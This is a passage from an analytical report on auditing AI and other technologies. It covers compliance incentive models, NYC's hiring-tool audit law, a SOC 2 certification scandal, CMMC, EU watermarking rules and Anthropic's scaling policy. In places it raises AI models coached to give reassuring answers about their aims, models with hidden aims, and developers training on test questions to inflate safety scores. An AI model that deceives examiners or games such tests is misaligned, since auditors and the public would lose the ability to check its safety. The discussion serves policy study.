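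Compulsory tests can also take time from better methods. Chapman writes that engineers on one project spent about 30 working days using test equipment without finding an error that SPARK's tools led them to in about an hour. Lockheed used SPARK for most of the core software in the C-130J transport aircraft's mission computer and reported saving 80% of its expected budget for the kind of test shown in the table. Chapman worked for Praxis, which supplied SPARK, but Lockheed had little reason to exaggerate the savings.

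Neither side has a practical way to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and they disagree about how far the duties can substitute for that demonstration. An auditor can certify that developers met every Level A objective. That does not establish the failure rate, although a passenger might easily assume it does.

### Unknown means and unknown tests

In 1970, carmakers did not know how to meet the emissions limits, but anyone could find out whether a car met them, so Honda and the catalyst makers could prove that their inventions worked even when larger companies doubted it. The EPA could postpone a limit and still know how far each car was from meeting it. A programming team whose software failed less than once in a billion hours could not prove it in the same way. For decades, its record might look the same as that of a team whose software failed 100 times as often.

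Defence Standard 00-55 does not fit neatly into either group. A reviewer can check a proof, and a computer can replay it, so the ministry could have found out whether Praxis had done what the standard required. However, it inspected none of the SHOLIS proofs. Nobody could measure how much the proofs improved helicopter safety, but the developers had reason to value them because they uncovered real faults.

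The limit on data leaving an AI weight enclave resembles the emissions limits, while the requirement for "adequate safeguards" on an AI system more capable than people is closer to the aviation target. Chips that resist physical attack fall in between. Specialists can try to break one, but their failure does not show that a better-funded team would also fail.

The known test was only part of the reason cars became cleaner. The Clean Air Act applied to every manufacturer selling in the United States, and each car that broke the rules could bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Ministry of Defence was only one customer, and suppliers who disliked its standard could look for work elsewhere. The airbag mandate also took more than twenty years to reach every new car, even though engineers fixed the problem with the test dummy early on.

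## Why do unverifiable requirements turn into paperwork, and when do they not?

If a company can earn the same certificate with documents as with a real control, it saves money by writing only the documents, unless someone is likely to notice. Fewer people will notice if there is no test of the control, although employees, accidents and expert customers can still expose the company. A test doesn't help much if nobody uses it carefully, as happened with New York City's rules on AI hiring tools.

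### A small model of compliance

The numbers in this model are only illustrations. Suppose real compliance costs a company *c*, and paper compliance costs *p*. If someone catches the company faking, it loses *F* in fines, damages and lost business. The chance of that is *q*, so faking costs p + qF on average. A company that cares only about cost will comply in earnest if

c − p < qF.

With c = 20, p = 1 and F = 100, *q* must exceed 19 ÷ 100 = 0.19. Doubling the penalty halves the chance of detection needed. But if there is no test and no other way to catch the company, *q* is zero and no penalty is large enough.

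A poor test may be little better than none. Suppose examiners also fail honest companies by mistake, with probability *r*. Honest compliance then costs c + rF, and the condition becomes

c − p < (q − r)F.

If the test catches 30% of fakers but also fails 25% of honest companies, the penalty must exceed 19 ÷ 0.05 = 380. Without the false alarms, it would only have to exceed about 63. If an examiner questions an AI model about its aims and gets the same reassuring answers from an honest model and a coached one, *q* equals *r*, and raising the penalty would achieve nothing.

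Some companies want the control for their own reasons. If it is worth *b* to them, its net cost is *c* − *b*. With these numbers, a company complies even when *q* is zero if *b* exceeds 19. The makers of the Mondex cash card were probably in this position.

If nobody can build the control, *c* is effectively infinite, and a company can only fake compliance, stay out of the market, or persuade someone to relax the rule.

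### Who can catch a company without a test?

Employees often know more than examiners. Suppose 22 people know that a company is faking, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it convincingly. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20,

which is just enough in the example. Independence is doubtful, because colleagues tend to share the same fears and loyalties. Employees also can't report what they don't know. They can reveal that a company never ran the safety tests it described, but they may have no better idea than the auditor whether a model will pursue aims its developer never intended.

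Accidents can expose a fake control too. One with a 5% chance of failing visibly each year has about a 23% chance of doing so over five years. But genuine controls sometimes fail, and an investigator may struggle to tell bad luck from fraud. The company's ability to pay also limits the threat of punishment for the worst accidents. Even if an accident did thousands in damage, a company worth 50 could lose only 50, so *q* would have to exceed 0.38 for the threat to work.

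Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, which raises *q*, but they can also give companies a reason not to create such records. Inspection by expert buyers doesn't have that drawback. When the National Security Agency's specialists attacked the INTEGRITY kernel with access to its source code, the vendor had little chance of passing with documents alone. Few other customers have such specialists, so most have to rely on an auditor.

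### The auditor's side

The company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Suppose that a strict verdict makes a client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, and that losing the client would cost the auditor 50 in future fees. A strict verdict then costs the auditor 20 on average. If being exposed as too lenient would cost 100, the auditor makes more money by being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure is less likely when no test exists, because it is hard for anyone to show that the verdict was wrong.

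Companies can also shop around. If each of five laboratories has an independent 20% chance of passing a weak product, a vendor that can try them all has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of finding one that does. A precise test would make shopping much less useful, because the laboratories would nearly always agree.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that AI audits could devolve into a "checkbox exercise". It recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

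These measures would make leniency riskier, but without a test, anyone reviewing the auditors has the same problem the auditors do. A reviewer can establish that a team skipped interviews or ignored evidence, but not that a careful team reached the wrong conclusion about something nobody can measure.

Auditors in that position still need something to examine, so they ask for policies, minutes and training records. They can also use these records to show that they did their job if something later goes wrong. Vendors wrote documents for Orange Book evaluators for a similar reason. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors generally tend to check an organisation's systems for controlling its work more than the work itself, and that the organisation changes how it operates to make itself easy to audit. His account of how auditing spread through business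 and public services is a plausible explanation for the paperwork, but it is an interpretation and doesn't measure how often audits fail.

### Companies that comply and still miss the goal

In the model so far, honest compliance achieves the rule's purpose. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell questioned this assumption in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 review of research on organisations that distinguishes two gaps. In one, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In the other, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy doesn't produce the intended result. Better detection can close the first gap but not the second, because there the organisation is already complying.

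AI safety has examples of both. Anthropic's practice departed from its policy when its bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. The company disclosed this itself, which suggests an error more than a pretence. METR raised a problem of the second kind when it questioned whether Anthropic's safeguards would be enough for a more capable model, even if employees applied every one as written.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that closing the gap between rules and practice can widen the gap between practice and goals. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, such as Fairtrade, in fields where outsiders can't easily see what producers do or trace its effects. Standard setters try to prevent cheating by writing detailed, uniform rules, attaching strong incentives and teaching everyone the same practices. But the problems are complicated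 and differ from place to place, so a uniform rule may be wrong for many of the people who follow it.

Child labour is one of Wijen's examples. A complete ban is much easier to check than a duty to act in children's interests. But some small farmers said that enforcing the ban could cut their families' income and make it harder to send their children to school.

A strict checklist can get more companies to comply than a flexible rule does and still achieve less. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all companies sincerely follow a flexible rule and it achieves its goal in 60% of them, for an overall success rate of 30%. If 90% comply with a strict checklist but it works in only 30% of them, the overall rate falls to 27%. An AI standard could have this problem if it made every developer pass the same fixed set of test questions. Auditors could easily check the scores, but developers could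 train their models on similar questions and raise the scores without making the models safer.

Wijen's paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether the trade-off occurs or how large it is. Some of the studies it cites on sustainability standards found benefits, while others found little or no effect, or even a negative one. These mixed results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some standards are better than others. A later, more specific framework, *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, distinguishes opacity caused by complex, changing conditions from opacity caused by people's difficulty in interpreting an issue and acting on it. Under this framework, rigid standards are effective where issues are transparent.

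Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to treating the two gaps as one problem. Organisations that adopt a policy for show are trying to look legitimate, whereas organisations with an ineffective policy have a technical problem. The dispute is partly about academic traditions, but the distinction matters for AI standards because a regulator can respond to pretence with inspections and fines, while a safeguard that doesn't work requires somebody to invent a better one.

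### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose job candidates unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

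The law's main measure, the impact ratio, is easy to calculate. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. But the other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies could use identical software and have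 different duties, and an outsider couldn't tell a company that was breaking the law from one that the law didn't cover, which the study calls "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit may give a plaintiff the evidence to bring one. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying the maximum for a year, its expected fine is $5,475. Publishing nothing is cheaper if the audit and the extra legal risk would cost more than that.

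The city did little to raise the chance of a fine. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. That department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

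The requirement to publish a proper audit was therefore checkable, but the department missed most of what a closer reading found. It had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. A legislator who replaces an untestable requirement with a testable one also has to pay for competent inspectors.

Many of the audits were also weak. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations.

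| What they looked at | What they found |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | 75% of reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data and 9% didn't make the source clear |
| Missing information | 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants |
| Impact ratios | 53% of audits had at least one below 0.8 |
| Calculation | 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out |
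| Repetition | Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report from 2024 |

In some of the test data, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Such data can reveal almost nothing about how the tool treats real people. An employer could also rely on an audit that pooled data from other companies and included little or none from the employer itself. The rules allowed this, so an employer could comply without making much progress towards the goal.

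Missing information can change the result completely. Suppose 100 women are known to have applied and 45 advanced, while half of the men did. The women's ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from

(45 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 to (95 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.27.

Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

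One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. The auditor could be lenient, or clients could be keeping their failures private.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, concluded from interviews with 17 practitioners and experts that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of independent audits that made hiring fairer. The incentive model fits the record well, but the law's narrow scope would probably have kept the number of audits low even with good enforcement.

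The next few years may help to distinguish between these explanations. The department promised to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. If weak enforcement was the main problem, more and better audits should appear under the same law. If employers mostly decide that the law doesn't cover them, the number of audits may hardly change.

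### Hundreds of nearly identical reports

A 2026 scandal over security certificates involved even more mature requirements. Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes and assesses the supplier's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that such a report can decide who wins a contract. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to cut the work of getting a report from weeks or months to days. By January 2026, it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

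In March, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. In *Delve* (2026), the group called the firms that signed the reports "certification mills". The company denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that an employee gave the group internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. About a week later, the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme. Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly cited a loss of trust, in a leaked message quoted in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), but that isn't a finding about the reports.

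The most striking figures come from a leak of 494 SOC 2 reports. All but one were essentially the same document, including the same grammatical mistakes, according to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*. All 259 reports that covered a period of time said that the company had had no security incidents. If each company had had only a 2% chance of an incident, the chance of no incidents at all would have been

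0.98²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.5%.

Small companies may have few incidents or define them narrowly, and some shared wording is normal in such reports, but copied mistakes are harder to explain. A customer who received one report would have seen nothing odd, because the pattern appeared only when somebody compared hundreds of them.

If the allegations are true, companies faked compliance with requirements that auditors have long known how to check. Many buyers wanted to see a report and had no reason to ask how the auditor had tested anything. They may have a reason now, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal trouble themselves.

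AI also makes documents cheaper to produce, and faking paperwork is expensive when it takes months. If *p* is 10 in the earlier example, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make a company comply in earnest. If AI lowers *p* to 1 and leaves the cost of the real control unchanged, the required chance of detection rises to 19%. But AI can also compare hundreds of reports and flag copied passages, so certification bodies could use it to raise *q*.

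### Can paperwork turn into practice?

Defenders of ambitious requirements can accept most of this and still argue that partly empty compliance is useful. To produce the documents, a company has to hire people, give them a budget and agree on what the terms mean. Those people may later do the real work. In the model, having them in place lowers *c*. If *c* falls from 20 to 12, the required chance of detection falls from 19% to 11%.

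A public promise may also raise *F*, because critics can hold the company to it. Haack and Schoeneborn describe managers who publicly commit to a standard to protect their company's reputation and then find themselves "morally entrapped". They cite several studies in which symbolic gestures led to real changes, including András Tilcsik's *From ritual to reality*, about a post-communist government agency. If the promise raises *F* from 100 to 150 and *c* has already fallen to 12, a 7% chance of detection is enough.

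Some evidence of this comes from New York, where Local Law 144 created work for a new group of auditors. One said in an interview that the law had made clients think about responsible AI, and that the audits gave staff a single document about each system and a common language for discussing it. Some auditors also sold training and advice on data management, and two said that this paid better than the audits. These are auditors' accounts of their own usefulness, so they don't establish that hiring became fairer, but they suggest that some clients paid for more than the required report.

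The published audits were also useful because outsiders could examine them. The comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems, and Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test data, only because employers had put their reports online. Even poor paperwork makes problems more likely to be detected later if anyone can read it. Had the reports been confidential, they would have shielded everyone involved from that scrutiny. Unfortunately, public criticism of the few employers that published also gives the others another reason not to publish.

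The Orange Book is better evidence that a demanding rule can build skills. Blacker's programmers learned formal notation because the system needed an A1 rating. But they were trying to meet the requirement, and the specifications affected the product. A compliance department that only fills in templates may learn little about security, and it will probably get better at obtaining certificates if managers reward it for them.

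The argument about public promises also depends on critics being able to see whether a company has kept its word. They can easily see whether an AI company has published a safety framework or hired a safety team. But if the company promises that its models have no hidden aims, critics may have no evidence that it broke the promise until something goes wrong.

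## How can an AI standard include an immature control?

Drafters have at least eight ways to handle an immature control, from leaving it out to banning the risky activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Their choice affects what an auditor can check in the meantime and who bears the consequences if a way to verify the control is developed late or never. Two of the closest precedents are a US defence programme and an AI company's safety policy, and the approach changed in both in 2026.

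### Ruling out a secret training run

Suppose a committee wants to require that "an outside auditor can rule out undisclosed training runs". No company could meet this requirement as written, because even a student's experiment on a single chip is a training run. The committee has to set a minimum size for the runs that count. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the clauses below use that figure and cover the previous 12 months.

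An auditor could try compute accounting, the comparison of chip use with reported runs. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. In a year they could perform at most

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 3.15 × 10²⁷ operations.

Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the auditor knows only that they ran at 30% to 40% of their maximum, the uncertainty is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide three runs. To rule out one run, the auditor would have to narrow that range to about three percentage points. The auditor must also tell training apart from ordinary use, which is hard because in much of modern training the model writes answers, just as it does for customers. The calculation also leaves out any chips the company rented under another name.

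| Choice | What the clause could say | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | "The developer shall keep a register of its training runs." | The register |
| Recommend it | "The developer should let an outside auditor look for undisclosed runs." | None needed; a volunteer can show the auditor's report |
| Reserve a level | "Level 4: an outside auditor has ruled out undisclosed runs. This level is not yet open." | None until the level opens |
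| Wait for a test | "An outside auditor shall rule out undisclosed runs, starting one year after the standards body approves a test." | The approval, then a pass |
| Fix a date | "From January 2029, an outside auditor shall rule out undisclosed runs." | From 2029, the auditor's signed finding |
| Require what is feasible | "An outside auditor shall rule out undisclosed runs as far as technically feasible." | A record of the methods available, those used, and the reasons for rejecting the rest |
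| Require pilots | "Each year the developer shall fund an independent search for runs hidden on purpose, and publish the results." | The contract and the results, including any runs the search missed |
| Forbid the activity | "The developer shall not train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until an outside auditor has ruled out undisclosed runs." | A finding that no auditor can honestly give yet |

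### Leaving it out or only recommending it

Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a committee would have to leave out the requirement on secret runs and require something like the register instead. An auditor can already compare a register with the company's logs, but a company that hides a run will probably keep it out of both. Until a test for secret runs exists, the public bears the risk, and an honest company can't show that it isn't hiding any. Regulators who adopt the standard may also assume that it covers everything important, unless the committee lists what it left out.

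A standard can at least keep an immature control in its text by recommending it. ISO also publishes Technical Specifications for subjects where the technology is still developing, or where a committee expects to agree on a full standard eventually but not immediately. The committee normally reviews the document within three years and decides whether to keep it, revise it, withdraw it or turn it into a full standard. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a Technical Specification on the controllability of automated AI systems.

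Publishing a control in a Technical Specification doesn't avoid the rule that requirements must be verifiable, because the same drafting rules apply. A committee can publish sooner and learn from users, but it must still use "should", which makes the control a recommendation, when nobody can verify it. Companies that adopt the control voluntarily then pay for audits that their competitors skip. A recommendation can fail because everyone ignores it, or because a large buyer copies it into a contract and makes it binding before a test exists.

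### Empty levels and missing tests

A standard can reserve a level for future controls, as the Orange Book did in its "Beyond Class A1" section. Developers can then see what may be required later without having to do anything now. Auditors have nothing to check at that level, and the public again bears the harm from delay. The main danger is that nobody ever writes the level's requirements.

Anthropic tried a riskier version in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first edition, in 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explains that it intentionally left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. But the policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if its models became too capable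 for its safeguards, so the company could be bound by requirements it had not yet written.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, describes the effect on staff in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need it within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development or something close to it. Staff could either try desperate long shots ("Hail Marys") or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

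Anthropic originally committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that it dropped this commitment in March 2025, two months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

If a clause takes effect only once a test exists, companies don't have to meet a requirement that no one can verify. But someone has to develop the test, and that can take a long time, as the wait for a US test of encryption modules' resistance to non-invasive attacks shows. Companies lose nothing while they wait, so they have little reason to fund the test and some reason to argue against approving it.

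The clause should therefore name who decides and what result is good enough. For secret training runs, companies could leave some of their real runs off the list they give the auditor, after depositing the full list with a third party. If the auditor's method finds only 90% of such runs, the chance that it finds 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

Finding all 29 would therefore show with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 90% of runs like these. Few companies carry out 29 runs above 10²⁶ operations in a year, so several companies would have to pool their runs or use smaller ones. A company actually trying to deceive the auditor might also hide a run better than these were hidden.

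Some clauses take effect when a model reaches a certain capability, which can be just as hard to measure. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of overall progress. In the policy's example, companies normally get a threefold gain each year from more computing power and another threefold gain from better algorithms, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic redefined the threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

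### A date on the calendar

A fixed date for requiring the control lets companies and toolmakers plan. Until that date, an auditor can check only preparations, such as contracts and staffing. If the test isn't ready by then, either companies lose sales through no fault of their own or the authority has to postpone or drop the requirement.

The US defence department has retreated twice on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. The original version took effect in November 2020, with five levels and compulsory certification. A year later, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) announced that the programme would have three levels instead of five and would drop the practices unique to CMMC at every level, not only the top two.

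The department replaced the controls it cut with requirements from existing government standards. The new top level includes 24 requirements from a NIST publication on advanced threats, according to the Department of Defense's announcement of the final rule, and government assessors check them. In its 2021 notice, the department gave streamlining as the aim and mentioned no practice that assessors had been unable to verify. The cut is therefore weak evidence about immature requirements, although it shows how easily a department can drop controls that appear in no other standard.

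The second retreat is more instructive. From 10 November 2026, the programme's next phase would have required outside certificates from contractors that had been assessing themselves, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). The department, now called the Department of War, suspended that phase in July. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed compliance costs and bureaucracy. Its memorandum also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*.

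In May, experts interviewed for Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, had said that the programme needed thousands of assessors but had only around 100. Suppose 80,000 contractors needed certificates, which is roughly what the department had expected. If each assessor could examine two a week, or about 100 a year, they would need

80,000 ÷ (100 × 100) = 8 years.

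These requirements were mature, in that contractors knew how to meet them and assessors knew how to check them, but there were too few assessors. A 2029 deadline for ruling out secret training runs could also fail for lack of assessors, even if researchers perfected compute accounting in 2028.

Contractors that prepared early also paid for certificates that their competitors no longer need. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the department's request for comments supported the pause. But many of them stood to save money. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who had earlier led the development of CMMC, opposed loosening the standard. By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according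 to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### "As far as technically feasible"

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

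An examiner can already test part of this. If a company hides a faint pattern in its images, the examiner can crop or compress one and check whether a detector still finds the pattern. Text is harder, because paraphrasing a passage may remove a statistical pattern in its word choice. The same clause covers both, but an examiner can expect much more from an image generator. As techniques for text improve, the duty becomes stricter without a new law.

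The timetable was less flexible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, two years after it came into force. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The first draft of a voluntary code on how to comply appeared only in December 2025. The draft called for companies to combine several marking techniques, such as an invisible watermark and information attached to the file, because no single technique was enough.

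For secret training runs, an auditor applying a feasibility clause could check today that the company had opened its logs and chip inventory. The company would pay for whatever methods exist, and the public would bear the remaining risk. The clause fails if the company tries one weak method and calls all the others infeasible. Companies usually know more than regulators about what is feasible, as the US Environmental Protection Agency found with car exhaust. A regulator could publish a yearly list of methods it considers feasible and require companies to explain why they hadn't used any method on it.

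### Paying for attempts

A committee can also require companies to attempt an immature control, whether or not they succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pilots of its upper audit levels, and a committee could make those pilots mandatory. An auditor can immediately check a pilot's contract, spending and published results. Companies would start paying right away, which gives them a reason to want a cheap, reliable test.

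Anthropic's current policy includes something similar, a public roadmap of goals that should be "ambitious but achievable". The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. According to its page of policy updates, Anthropic had launched them by 2 April 2026, five weeks after the roadmap appeared, and had replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

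A research duty can fail because a company can meet it by launching a project, without learning anything. The company could also choose pilots that are bound to succeed, or keep running them for years so that no binding rule ever follows. If the duty is to test a search for hidden training runs, the clause should let someone other than the developer choose which runs to hide, and require the developer to publish the failures.

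### Forbidding the activity until it is safe

A ban puts the burden of delay on the developer, who can't proceed until the test exists. If everyone obeys, it protects the public better than any of the other clauses. But in the worked example the ban is circular, because an auditor can't confirm that the developer has stopped training without being able to detect undisclosed training runs.

Anthropic's old policy came close to a voluntary ban. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". However, a footnote says that if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, as long as it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

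In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop most state hackers is now a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons: it couldn't tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The first problem arose in biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic considered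 defining ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

Karnofsky adds that, under the old policy, he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work, with little visible benefit to the public. Even a lower threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, was hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that showing a model had not crossed it was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When a test is unclear and the penalty is strict, a company has a strong reason to decide doubtful cases in its own favour.

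Critics mostly objected to Anthropic breaking its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees that Anthropic should have abandoned it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did well to admit the change in advance, but also made future agreements between companies and governments harder.

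In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they viewed the new policy negatively at first but became more positive. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and they never thought a pause was likely. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still largely grades itself.

Verification is still a problem under Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic found specific lists of future controls "overly rigid", so it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It concedes that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would ideally like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. The yearly outside review of its compliance covers only procedures, so a reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published an argument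 on time without judging whether the argument is correct.

### The case for binding early

Supporters of early requirements can point to Anthropic's experience. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers. Researchers prioritized software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, largely because the policy required results. The work also depended on getting dozens of smaller decisions right, such as how to handle complaints from customers whom the software had wrongly blocked. Having a public goal made it easier to get help from teams with other priorities.

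This is good evidence for technology-forcing inside a company. But examiners can at least test resistance to jailbreaks by attacking the model. Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares them to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved so much effort, and worries that the policy's emphasis on stolen model weights distracted from routine security.

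The SL5 Task Force's argument about lead times is a separate reason to make requirements binding early. A committee can accept this argument and still require only the parts that engineers already know how to build, such as secure buildings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, especially for health and defence. A large customer can create demand for audits before any law does. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC suggests that the customer should first check whether enough auditors are available.

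Voluntary levels may also go unused. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, partly because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would itself be a credible signal of demand and could help to create them. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that even softly binding commitments improved safety as long as Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. Karnofsky, however, thinks that most of the force of Anthropic's old policy came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had its leaders' support, which can also be true of goals that aren't binding.

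### The case for waiting

Cotra's warning that talk of "auditing" may be premature is partly about false assurance. If a certificate states that an auditor has ruled out secret training runs, few readers will ask how. A standards body can reduce this risk by printing the audit's limits on the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that each finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

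Early requirements can also commit developers to methods that soon go out of date. Anthropic's first policy specified tests with a sixfold safety margin, so that the company would have warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin, and that existing techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It replaced the figure with informal estimates. It also stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

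Drafters can reduce this problem by putting the method in a separate annex that they can update without reopening the whole standard. Someone still needs to be responsible for the annex, or it may stay empty, as the one for non-invasive attacks has.

The loss of credibility is harder to repair. Karnofsky fears that requirements that look unreasonable will turn people against safety rules in general, and that staff will follow the letter of the requirements instead of their purpose. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, as saying that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic retreated mainly because its competitors might not follow, and this concern applies much less to a law that covers all of them. Karnofsky replies that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right,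 a pilot at one company may help a future law more than an ambitious clause that nobody follows.

### One clause that combines several choices

A committee doesn't have to rely on a single choice. For secret training runs, it could write:

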